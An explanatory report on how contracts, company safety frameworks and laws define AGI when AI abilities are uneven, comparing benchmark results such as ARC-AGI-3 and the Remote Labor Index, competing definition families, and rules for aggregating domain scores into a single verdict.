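# How contracts, laws and company policies define AGI when AI abilities are uneven

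## What AGI definitions trigger and why uneven abilities strain them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI with broad abilities at or above human level, but there is no agreed wording beyond that. *AGI*, a briefing from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, collects several definitions. One from 1997 covers systems usable in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale with five levels. Two other definitions are purely economic, one set at $100 billion in profits and the other at 10% growth in world GDP. These differences are mostly a nuisance among researchers, but they become a practical problem when someone writes one of the definitions into a document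 that triggers payments or creates duties.

Contracts, company safety frameworks and laws all attach consequences to a definition of AGI, or do something close to it. A contract can change payments or a licence when AGI arrives. In the long partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI, for example, rights to OpenAI's technology have depended on it. A company safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. The framework determines whether a model goes on sale and with what safeguards. Laws require the developers of certain models to test, report and answer to a regulator.

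In each case, the trigger is the event that sets off the consequence. The term "AGI" appears mainly in contracts. Safety frameworks mostly use capability thresholds, which describe a level of ability in one domain, such as helping to build a biological weapon. Laws have relied on the size of the training run. All three still need a way to decide whether a particular AI is capable enough, even though it is very good at some things and poor at others.

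### Models, systems and tests

A model is the trained network, in effect a very large file of numbers. A system is the model plus the software around it, which engineers call a harness. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a harness controls which tools the model can use and what carries over from one request to the next, and it manages the text the model is given.

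A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. An evaluation is a broader assessment of what a model or system can do, and it may combine benchmarks with expert probing or trials on people. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It is an input that gives little direct information about ability, but a developer can count it before anyone tests the model, which makes it attractive to lawmakers as a stand-in for ability.

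### An uneven profile from late 2026

A capability profile lists a system's results on many kinds of task separately. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) built one with ten domains taken from a standard theory of human intelligence. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things and retain them. The paper calls such a profile "jagged". Models have improved a great deal since, but their profiles are still uneven. Two benchmarks show this well because each includes a comparison with human performance.

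ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests how efficiently a system learns something unfamiliar. It uses small turn-based games with no instructions, so the player must explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan a route to it. People can solve all of the games. Before launch, the foundation had about 500 members of the public play, without selecting them for puzzle experience. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it.

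ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with an adapted one. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The adapted harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. With the adapted harness and the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The reasoning setting mattered mostly under the standard harness, where scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, while scores under the adapted harness were all at least 96.7%.

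OpenAI had found the same sensitivity in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score tripled when engineers retained its reasoning and turned on compression.

The gap has narrowed a little since. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, the November successor, reached 100% with the adapted harness and 70.3% with the standard one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness at 81.2%, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon drops from 97.5% on the adapted harness to 49.8% on the standard one. GPT-6.2 Astra would therefore meet a clause reading "scores at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3" with the adapted harness but not with the standard one. Citing the official published score might not help, because ARC Prize's *Results* page lists a single ARC-AGI-3 figure per model,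 and for GPT-6.2 it is the 100%. A drafter who cited that page would have chosen the adapted harness, perhaps without knowing it. ARC Prize regards results from the two harnesses as answers to different questions, and expects a future AGI to manage the games on the standard one.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on work that is much closer to a job. It contains 240 freelance projects in fields such as game development, architecture, product design, data analysis and video, most of them bought from professionals who had already done the work for clients. Each project includes a written brief, the input files and the professional's deliverable. The professionals spent a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9 hours per project, and the median cost was $200 and the mean about $630. An AI agent receives the brief and the input files and must produce the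 finished work.

Human evaluators then compare the AI's deliverable with the professional's. They first tried detailed marking schemes but dropped them because a design could meet every criterion and still look amateurish. They now judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as completing the commissioned job at least as well as the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time, which is high for this kind of judgement.

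When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* puts the best score in mid-2026 at 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5, though better software around the models may account for some of the rise. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, from November 2026, gives the newest figures: 41.3% for Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. It has no figure for GPT-6.2 Astra, so GPT-6 Astra is the OpenAI model that can be profiled more fully. Several of the high scores below come from that model's launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

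| Test | Kind of task | GPT-6 Astra | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Cybersecurity | 100% | OpenAI |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted harness | Learning unfamiliar games | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 98% | OpenAI |
| OSWorld 2.1 (partial set) | Operating a computer | 79.5% | Anthropic |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | Learning unfamiliar games | 62.7% | ARC Prize |
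| FrontierCode 2.0 | Software engineering | 42.8% | Anthropic |
| RoboDojo Sim | Simulated robotics | 29.8% | Anthropic |
| Remote Labor Index | Whole freelance projects | 20.8% | Anthropic |

The percentages in different rows are not directly comparable, because each depends on how hard the test's makers made the questions. Scores of 98% on very hard mathematics and 43% on a demanding coding test do not show that the model is twice as good at mathematics as at coding. Only the ARC-AGI-3 and Remote Labor Index rows come with a human comparison from the sources just described. The model was better than the typical person at learning a new game (ARC-AGI-3), but worse than the professional on about four in five projects (Remote Labor Index).

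Even benchmarks that compare AI with people use different kinds of people. ARC-AGI-3 uses ordinary members of the public. The Remote Labor Index compares AI with a different specialist for each project, across 23 categories of work, and no single freelancer could match all of them. A score of 20.8% therefore doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra is less versatile than a person. The index also leaves out a good deal of paid work, so even a perfect score would not cover jobs that need physical labour, dealings with other people during the project, or a long wait before anyone can judge the result.

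Different models have different weaknesses. Claude Fable 5.2 gets 64.9% on the robotics test, where GPT-6 Astra gets 29.8%. Tests may also miss some weaknesses entirely. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. That is one reviewer's impression, but a definition of AGI based on a list of tests could overlook this kind of weakness.

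### From a list to a yes or no

An AGI trigger is either met or not, and that determines, for example, whether a licence has lapsed or safeguards are compulsory. Somebody has to turn a list of an AI's uneven abilities into that yes-or-no decision, and the same evidence can support very different verdicts.

When the research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, the results depended on whether it counted grading items or finished tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded the output against the standards Epoch would apply to an employee, on tasks such as graphic design and planning research. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every task had a person submitted it. The next generation still finished no tasks to that standard. *How good are Fable 5.2 and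 GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that neither model met it.

A single summary score does not solve the problem of uneven abilities. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one figure, and in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, GPT-6 Astra scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167. If a contract referred to "the most capable model", that would mean GPT-6 Astra by the overall index but Fable 5.1 by the software engineering score, which a software firm might care about more.

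A trigger can fire too early if it depends on a narrow ability. Suppose a licence ends once a system matches the typical person at learning unfamiliar tasks, as measured by ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra met that condition in September 2026, at least with the adapted harness, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", as Franzen reported in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026). The licensee would have lost its rights to a system that still failed most commissioned freelance work. ARC Prize, which created the test, declined to call the model AGI. It had said at launch that a top score would not be proof of AGI, and it points out that the test's games have fixed rules and closed goals, which the real world mostly lacks.

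The opposite error is a trigger that never fires because some weakness remains. If the clause requires professional quality in every category of remote work, Fable 5.2, at 41.3%, falls far short. But a successor that passed 95% of the projects could also fail if the remaining 5% included all the work in one category, such as audio production. The ten-domain profile from Hendrycks and colleagues has the same problem if a drafter requires full marks in every domain. GPT-5's zero for memory storage would have kept it from qualifying as AGI however high its other nine scores became. A company that loses money when the trigger fires also has little reason to fix the last weakness, or to publish the test showing that it has.

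Waiting for an AI's last weakness to disappear is especially problematic when the concern is harm. Fable 5.2 fails nearly six in ten freelance projects, yet Anthropic considers the model's abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry advanced enough for someone to misuse them in wide-reaching cyberattacks or to build bioweapons. By default, it sends many queries on these topics to less capable models. A rule that required safeguards only at general, human-level ability would not have covered this model, which is a good reason for safety frameworks to test one domain at a time. OpenAI does this too. Its risk assessment for GPT-6.2, as laid out by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, has separate sections on biological threats, cyber threats and AI self-improvement.

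Whether an early or a late trigger is worse depends on the document. In a contract, one party gains roughly what the other loses from either error, so each can be expected to negotiate for the error that suits it. In a safety framework, an early trigger loses the developer sales and hinders legitimate users. Anthropic has already had to loosen Fable 5's biology safeguards to reduce false alarms, and it runs verification programmes through which security teams and life scientists can apply for fuller access. The harm from a late trigger falls on people outside the company who had no say in the threshold. A law has both problems, and legislators are slow to amend it. In October 2025 a legislator could have set a threshold of 40% on the Remote Labor Index, sixteen times the best score at the time, and reasonably expected it to last for years, but Fable 5.2 passed it thirteen months later.

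## Choosing what a definition counts

Setting a threshold of 40% on the Remote Labor Index means first choosing to count finished freelance projects. Other definitions of AGI count other things, and an uneven system can score very differently depending on what is counted. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, groups published definitions by what they treat as an achievement. Some count economic work, and others count performance on tasks, sometimes on a scale. Others count human mental abilities or efficiency at learning new skills. A final group of critics thinks AGI is too vague to test. Definitions from different families can both use the term "human-level", even when one measures output and the other measures learning.

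### Economic work

The best-known economic definition is in OpenAI's 2018 charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter attaches a duty to this definition. If a safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI commits to stop competing with it and start helping it. The charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical condition. Whether the duty has arisen depends on what the definition means. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), repeats the mission of making AGI benefit everyone but does not define the term.

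The word "humans" could mean average adults, people who do the job for a living, or the best in the field. A system that drafts contracts better than the average adult may be useless to a law firm. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) matches the charter's threshold to a level at which a system equals the 99th percentile of skilled adults. The charter's text doesn't require a standard that high, and a party that wanted the definition to be met early would argue for comparing the system with the median worker.

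"Economically valuable work" in OpenAI's 2018 charter might include physical labour. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind guess that it doesn't, because OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021, but a decision made three years later is weak evidence of what the charter meant. They also point out that some abilities linked to intelligence have no clear price. Book sales may reflect artistic creativity, and a chief executive's success may reflect emotional intelligence, but only indirectly.

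"Highly autonomous" doesn't specify how much autonomy is required, so it is unclear whether a system qualifies if a person approves each payment or checks the work once a day. It is also unclear whether the system must already be in use. A law or a cautious employer can prevent a capable system from being used, so Morris and colleagues prefer to count what a system could do.

"Outperform" could mean only that the work is better, or also that it is cheaper and more dependable. Such details can greatly change experts' forecasts. Aguilera Briones cites median survey forecasts of 2047 for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers, and of 2116 for the full automation of labour. The forecasts are older than today's models, but they differ by 69 years even though most readers would take the two descriptions to mean nearly the same thing.

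Finally, the plural "systems" could cover a single model, a model with a web browser and a calculator, or a thousand specialised agents that pass work to one another. If a group of agents counts as one system, a developer could meet the definition by combining agents that each have only narrow abilities.

A drafter can settle several of these points in a few words. For its own purposes, METR uses "AGI" only for AI that takes over nearly all non-physical work and does it as well as an expert, even on complex projects that last months. This definition excludes physical labour, sets expert performance as the standard and indicates roughly how long the tasks should be. It doesn't specify the cost or the exact share of work.

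### How "most" changes the verdict

Suppose a test covers 100 types of paid work. The system attempts each type many times, and reviewers compare every result with a professional's without knowing which is which. The success rate is the share of attempts that reviewers judge at least as good. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

| Group | Task types | Share of all wages | Success rate |
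|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 8% | 96% |
| B | 25 | 14% | 85% |
| C | 15 | 13% | 60% |
| D | 15 | 20% | 45% |
| E | 25 | 45% | 10% |

If beating professionals means succeeding more than half the time, the system passes in groups A, B and C. Those groups contain 60 of the 100 task types, so the system outperforms humans at "most" work when measured by number of task types. But those groups account for only 35% of wages (8 + 14 + 13), so the system fails when work is measured by wages.

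The charter has no required success rate either, and changing it moves the verdict again:

| Required success rate | Attempts allowed | Task types passed | Wages covered | "Most" by count? | "Most" by wages? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50% | 1 | 60 | 35% | Yes | No |
| 80% | 1 | 45 | 22% | No | No |
| 95% | 1 | 20 | 8% | No | No |
| 80% | Best of 3 | 75 | 55% | Yes | Yes |

In the last row, the system tries each job three times and submits the best result. Each attempt in group D fails 55% of the time, so the chance that all three fail is 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55, or about 17%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 83%, which exceeds the 80% requirement. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because a model that fails a job once is likely to fail it again for the same reason. Somebody also has to pick out the good attempt. If a paid professional does this, the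 system is less autonomous and more expensive than it appears in the table.

The count depends on how finely the drafter divides the work. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) mentions an American list of 232 work activities and a European list of about 14,000 skills. In the example, splitting ten of the failed task types into three each would give 60 passes out of 120, which is exactly half and no longer "most", even though the system would be no worse than before.

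Counting wages avoids this problem, since splitting a task does not change what employers pay for it in total, but a system could then move further from the threshold by succeeding at the work. If it does well enough to halve wages in groups A, B and C while other groups' wages stay the same, the share of total wages going to A, B and C falls from 35% to about 21%. A definition can prevent this by fixing a base year. One forecasting threshold, which Aguilera Briones cites, is met if AI could fill more than 90% of economic roles as they stood in 2025, whether or not employers have adopted it.

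### Depth and breadth of performance

*Levels of AGI*, by Morris and colleagues, rates how well a system performs (depth) separately from the range of tasks it can do (breadth), rather than drawing a single line between AGI and everything below it. An "Emerging" system equals or slightly outperforms an unskilled person. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one at least the 90th and an "Exceptional" one at least the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The comparison group depends on the task. For writing English, for example, it includes only people who are fluent in English. The paper originally called the Exceptional level "Virtuoso" but had changed the name by its September 2025 revision.

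Each level has a narrow and a general version. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is Superhuman but narrow. "Levels of AGI" rated ChatGPT and its rivals "Emerging AGI" as of September 2023. The 2025 revision keeps that rating, so it doesn't show how current models would rate. The paper describes Competent AGI as the best fit for most earlier definitions.

This framework treats physical ability as optional but requires that a system can learn new tasks and know when to ask for help. It rates autonomy on a separate scale, from a tool under full human control to an independent agent. A company could therefore own a Competent AGI and use it only to answer questions. Under the charter's wording, the same company could argue that it had no AGI because nothing it ran was "highly autonomous".

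If a definition counts a system's ability and not its use, the result can depend on who operates the system. Morris and colleagues rate DALL-E 2, an early image generator, as Expert because its pictures were better than most people could draw. They add that it may have been only Competent in practice, because most users couldn't write the prompts needed to get its best results. A drafter should decide whether a skilled operator or an ordinary customer runs the test.

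The framework is least precise about breadth. A Competent AGI has to reach the median of skilled adults on "most cognitive tasks", but the paper neither lists the tasks nor fixes the share. It suggests the share would be very high, though probably below 100%. The system in the worked example, with 60 of 100 task types, would satisfy the ordinary meaning of "most" but almost certainly fall short of the intended share. A contract that copied the paper's wording would invite a dispute over whether such a system qualifies.

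"Levels of AGI" proposes a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks, since no list could cover everything a general intelligence might do. This suits research, but in a contract it would let whoever controls the list change the threshold after both sides have signed. The parties could prevent this by naming a dated version, but that version would become outdated.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) relays another objection, from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, that the framework's two columns class systems as either narrow or general, with nothing between. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they instead proposed several levels of generality, based on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied those tasks are. This works better for uneven systems because it distinguishes one that handles 60 kinds of task from one that handles 95. The drafter of a contract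 still has to choose which level triggers payment.

### Human mental abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI without reference to the labour market, as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of "a well-educated adult". They divide these abilities into ten domains taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of research on ability tests. Some of the tasks are very easy for people, such as recalling an address from earlier in the day or noticing what is missing from a picture.

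"A Definition of AGI" rejects economic value as a measure because a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent. It also does not require one system to have the combined expertise of every educated person, since no individual has it. Its standard is easier to meet than the one in OpenAI's charter in that a system need not be able to replace surgeons, architects and tax lawyers. It is harder to meet in that a system without memory cannot qualify by earning a lot of money. Physical skills do not count under this definition.

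The choice of abilities affects which systems pass. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes another list of ten abilities, including attention, social cognition and metacognition, which is a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking. Hendrycks and colleagues have no separate domains for these three, though they test some social skills within other domains. They also make speed one of their ten domains. Burnell and colleagues would measure speed but leave it off their list, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. A slow but otherwise excellent system could therefore fail under Hendrycks and colleagues' list and pass under the DeepMind one.

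The definitions also compare AI with different groups of people. Burnell and colleagues would compare it with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, and report the percentage of them that the system outperforms. Hendrycks and colleagues say that full marks on their tests represent the performance of a "highly proficient" person, which is a higher standard than having a degree. A contract that said only "an educated adult" could mean either standard.

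The main weakness of these definitions is that they measure abilities without showing what follows from them. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that cannot plan to struggle with long tasks, but they acknowledge that researchers still have to establish how each ability relates to practical work. This is a serious problem for anyone deciding when a licence should end, because neither company can tell from a low attention score how much business it stands to lose.

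### Workarounds that hide a weakness

However, testing abilities separately can expose what Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to get round a weakness. For example, an engineer can load an entire codebase or months of correspondence into a very long context window (the text a model can take in at once), and the model will seem to remember things it never learned. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this inefficient and expensive, and they expect it to fail on work that builds up over days or weeks.

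Document search is another. Software looks up relevant passages and gives them to the model before it answers. This reduces invented facts, but it conceals the model's unreliable recall of what it learned in training and its lack of lasting memory of its own experience. One of the paper's memory tests requires the system to format a balance sheet to a new standard mentioned earlier in the week. A system that stores and searches conversations could pass, but it might still miss a lesson that nobody wrote down, such as a manager's habit of sending back long reports.

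Burnell and colleagues nevertheless favour testing the whole system with its built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose how a product works inside and it may be impossible to separate the model from the rest. Results for the model alone would also be a poor guide to the product that people use. They concede that the tools can spoil a test of a particular ability. If a system can go online during a quiz on historical events, the quiz measures search and not memory. They argue that the people in the comparison group should at least have the same tools.

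Whether a definition should count these workarounds depends on its purpose. If a payment depends on the work a system can do, the definition should count them, because the client receives the same report whether the system remembered a fact or looked it up. The test should include the cost of the workaround and run long enough to reveal whether it fails. A two-hour task cannot show whether searching old notes will replace memory over a three-month project. A danger threshold should also count workarounds, since a cyberattack does the same damage whether or not the model used search. A definition based on mental abilities should not count them, because a memory test with search switched on doesn't measure the system's own memory.

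The two ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6 Astra involve a similar choice. Someone who counts workarounds would use the higher score, from the adapted harness, and someone interested in what the model can do with little help would use the lower one.

### Efficiency at learning new skills

The ARC tests are based on a different idea of intelligence, from François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet treats skill at a task as only the output of intelligence, and defines intelligence itself as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". Measuring it means allowing for what the system already knew, how much experience it has had and how hard it is to generalise from that experience to the new tasks.

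Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after 20 rounds and the other after a million. A performance test would rate them equal, but Chollet would call the first more intelligent. With unlimited training, a developer can make a system highly skilled at almost any chosen task, and that system may still be useless at anything else.

Adjusting for a model's experience addresses a weakness of every fixed list of tasks, since developers can train models for the listed tasks. The adjustment is difficult in practice because it requires knowing what a model has trained on, and companies seldom publish that in full. The ARC tests deal with this by using puzzles that are meant to be new to everyone.

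*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a discussion of Chollet's paper, accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word. Aguilera Briones adds that a benchmark of this kind may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. GPT-6 Astra's results give that worry some support, since it excelled at the ARC games with the adapted harness but failed most freelance projects. Fast learning in a closed game evidently does not guarantee competence at professional work, so a definition based on such learning would suit a research prize better than a labour contract.

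### The view that AGI is too vague

Some writers doubt that AGI can serve as a threshold at all, because there are so many things a definition could count. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects widely differing definitions. One, from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, describes a flexible and general intelligence about as resourceful and reliable as a human's. Another requires AI to "perform all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats AGI as a family of related concepts and attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when it will arrive to differences in definition.

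OpenAI has used more than one measure. Fortune (2024) described the company's five-tier scale of progress, which includes AI able to do the "work of an organization", a stage missing from Google DeepMind's levels. Fortune also questioned ranking AI against human intelligence when intelligence has no accepted definition.

Aguilera Briones reports a stronger version of the argument. People who disagree about AGI often disagree about which abilities matter and what kind of future is worth building, and test results will not settle those disagreements.

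All this is a good reason to define "AGI" in any document that uses the term, and not to quote the charter as if it were a test. But it does not show that a testable definition is impossible. Two companies need only each other's agreement, so they can tie a payment to an arbitrary list of tasks. The argument is stronger against a law, because the people it binds did not negotiate the wording and may reject the values behind it.

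### Grading the definitions themselves

Aguilera Briones proposes a way to compare the families without declaring one of them true. The Definitional Alignment Framework for AGI (DAF-AGI) grades a definition low, partial or high on five criteria. First, the definition can be turned into a test whose result competent people would accept. Second, it requires breadth across different domains, in a structure that nobody can quietly adjust after seeing a system's results. Third, it states whether autonomy matters. Fourth, it specifies the human or other standard of comparison. Fifth, it keeps the same meaning over time. The framework gives no total score, because adding up the grades would hide the differences between definitions.

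| Definition graded | Testable | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than humans at a chosen set of tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| *Levels of AGI* | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Chollet, with the ARC tests | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

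The charter gets partial marks throughout because a reader can infer roughly what it requires, but it doesn't specify decisive details such as the occupations, quality, supervision, cost and date. A specific definition can still be unsuitable. Chollet's definition gets some of the best grades but would be an odd basis for a contract about labour.

A governance audit accompanies the grades and records who wrote the definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies that a system has met the definition, whether anyone outside can check or appeal, and who may revise it. For the charter, it records that OpenAI wrote the definition and that the authority to revise it is internal and undisclosed. The other party to a contract would want to know about a conflict of interest before signing, even though the conflict does not make the definition wrong.

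Aguilera Briones then applied the framework to the claim, typical of recent debate, that current AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the performance-based definition could support this claim, and only if people accepted the chosen tasks as broad enough. The definition from Hendrycks and colleagues also uses a well-educated adult as the benchmark but requires parity in every domain, and the models of the time fell short because they lacked long-term memory. The ARC tests did not support the claim either, since the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the private puzzles. *Levels of AGI* had placed the models it assessed at Emerging. The claim could not be judged under the economic definition without evidence that AI could replace workers broadly.

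This result is partly due to how Aguilera Briones set up the test, composing the claim from arguments in circulation and constructing the performance-based definition as a general type with no fixed list of tasks. Because that definition lets the claimant select the tasks, a claim about doing well on selected tasks was likely to meet it. The useful finding is that "a well-educated adult" seems like a precise standard but leads to opposite answers, depending on whether the AI must beat that adult at many things or match them at everything.

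Aguilera Briones acknowledges that one person chose the definitions, graded them and tested the claim, and that nobody has checked whether other graders would reach the same results. The evidence comes from sources published in 2024 and 2025, and the Emerging rating dates back to the models of 2023, so these verdicts don't apply to GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Someone would have to test those models under each definition.

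## Combining strengths and weaknesses into one verdict

A definition of AGI that lists several domains also needs an aggregation rule, which is a method for turning a model's scores in those domains into a single verdict. Two people can agree on every score and on the passing mark and still disagree about whether a system is AGI if one averages the scores and the other looks only at the lowest.

### Six rules applied to one profile

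Suppose a system is tested in ten domains, each scored from 0 to 100. It scores 100 in five and 20 in the other five, and the passing mark is 50.

The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average, here 60, so the system passes. This is a compensatory rule, meaning that strength in one domain makes up for weakness in another. The arithmetic mean compensates point for point, so ten extra points in mathematics cancel out ten missing points in memory.

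The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is about 45. High scores still raise the result, but the effect of an increase depends on its proportion to the original score. Raising one score from 20 to 40 has the same effect as raising another from 50 to 100, because both double.

The harmonic mean is stricter. It is 10 divided by the sum of 1/score across the domains, which gives 10 ÷ (5/100 + 5/20), or about 33. Similarly, a driver who covers half the distance at 100 km/h and half at 20 km/h averages only about 33 km/h, because the slow half takes most of the time. This rule makes sense if a typical job passes through every domain in turn and the weak ones delay the rest.

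A minimum rule ("every domain") counts only the lowest score, so strength elsewhere can't make up for it. A maximum rule, or any-domain rule, counts only the highest score, so weaknesses don't matter. The last option is to count the domains that reach the passing mark. Our system passes in five out of ten, which is enough if the definition requires "at least half" but not if it requires "most". Under this rule, a score just below the passing mark, such as 49, counts the same as 0.

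| Rule | Result | Passes at 50? | Lowest score the five weak domains could have and still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum (any domain) | 100 | Yes | 0 |
| Arithmetic mean | 60 | Yes | 0 |
| Share of domains | 5 of 10 | Only if half is enough | 0, if half is enough |
| Geometric mean | 45 | No | 25 |
| Harmonic mean | 33 | No | 33 |
| Minimum (every domain) | 20 | No | 50 |

The last column keeps the five strong domains at 100. Under the arithmetic mean, the system could fail completely in the other five and still pass. A second system with 60 in all ten domains would have the same arithmetic mean as the first, but it would pass under every rule.

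The choice of rule would matter little if models' abilities rose together, and they may have done so more in the past than they do now. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, describes a preliminary analysis by Krakauer of models' scores on four benchmarks. One common factor explained 92% of the variation in scores in 2023–2024, but only 64% after reasoning models arrived. Four benchmarks are too few to establish whether abilities in general have become more uneven.

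### Ten domains with equal weights

Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean of scores in ten domains. The domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which arranges human abilities in three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. One standard list has 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones and built their domains from the rest. Each domain is worth up to 10 points, and the total is the "AGI Score", on which 100 means AGI.

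| Domain | What the tests cover | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, correct usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems, planning, other people's beliefs | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
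| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, voice, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Simple tasks done quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

"A Definition of AGI" bases these scores on task descriptions and examples rather than a fixed set of questions, and anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers, but graders can reach different totals. The published total for GPT-5 has also changed, from 58% in the Center for AI Safety's *New AGI Definition and Senate Bill Would Establish Liability for AI Harms* to 57% in the current paper. A one-point difference could decide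 whether a contract's trigger is met.

Because no domain can earn more than 10 points, a total of 100 requires full marks in all of them. At that mark the arithmetic mean and the minimum rule agree, so the definition doesn't let a system make up for a weakness. The problem appears when a drafter sets a lower mark, such as 90, or when someone reads 57% as a little over halfway to AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall but 0% for memory storage, which would leave it with a form of "amnesia". They recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

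The domain scores are also averages. GPT-5 scored 6 points for auditory processing. It got full marks in speech recognition and two out of three for its voice, but nothing for phonetics, rhythm or musical judgement. In seven of the ten domains, it scored zero on at least one part. A clause requiring "at least 50 in every domain" would therefore still let strengths offset weaknesses within a domain. If the clause also applied to each part, GPT-5 would fail seven domains instead of the five in which it scored below 50.

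### Changing the weights or the list

Hendrycks and colleagues gave each domain 10% to reward breadth, but accepted that other weights could be reasonable. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objected that equal weighting is itself a strong claim. For instance, a slow system can still learn and reason, but one that retains nothing cannot build on experience. Reynolds proposed basing the weights mainly on how closely each ability correlates with general intelligence in people, and partly on which abilities the others depend on. The paper's illustrative weights are 14% for reasoning, 13% each for knowledge and mathematics, 12% each for working memory and for reading and writing, 8% each for vision and hearing, 7% each for memory storage and retrieval, and 6% for speed.

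With these weights, GPT-5's score rises from 57 to about 64 because memory storage now counts for 7% instead of 10%. This is odd, since the proposal began with a complaint about missing memory. A larger weight would not help much either. If memory storage counted for 20% and the other domains shrank equally, GPT-5 would still score about 51, because in an arithmetic mean a complete failure in one domain can lower the total by no more than that domain's weight.

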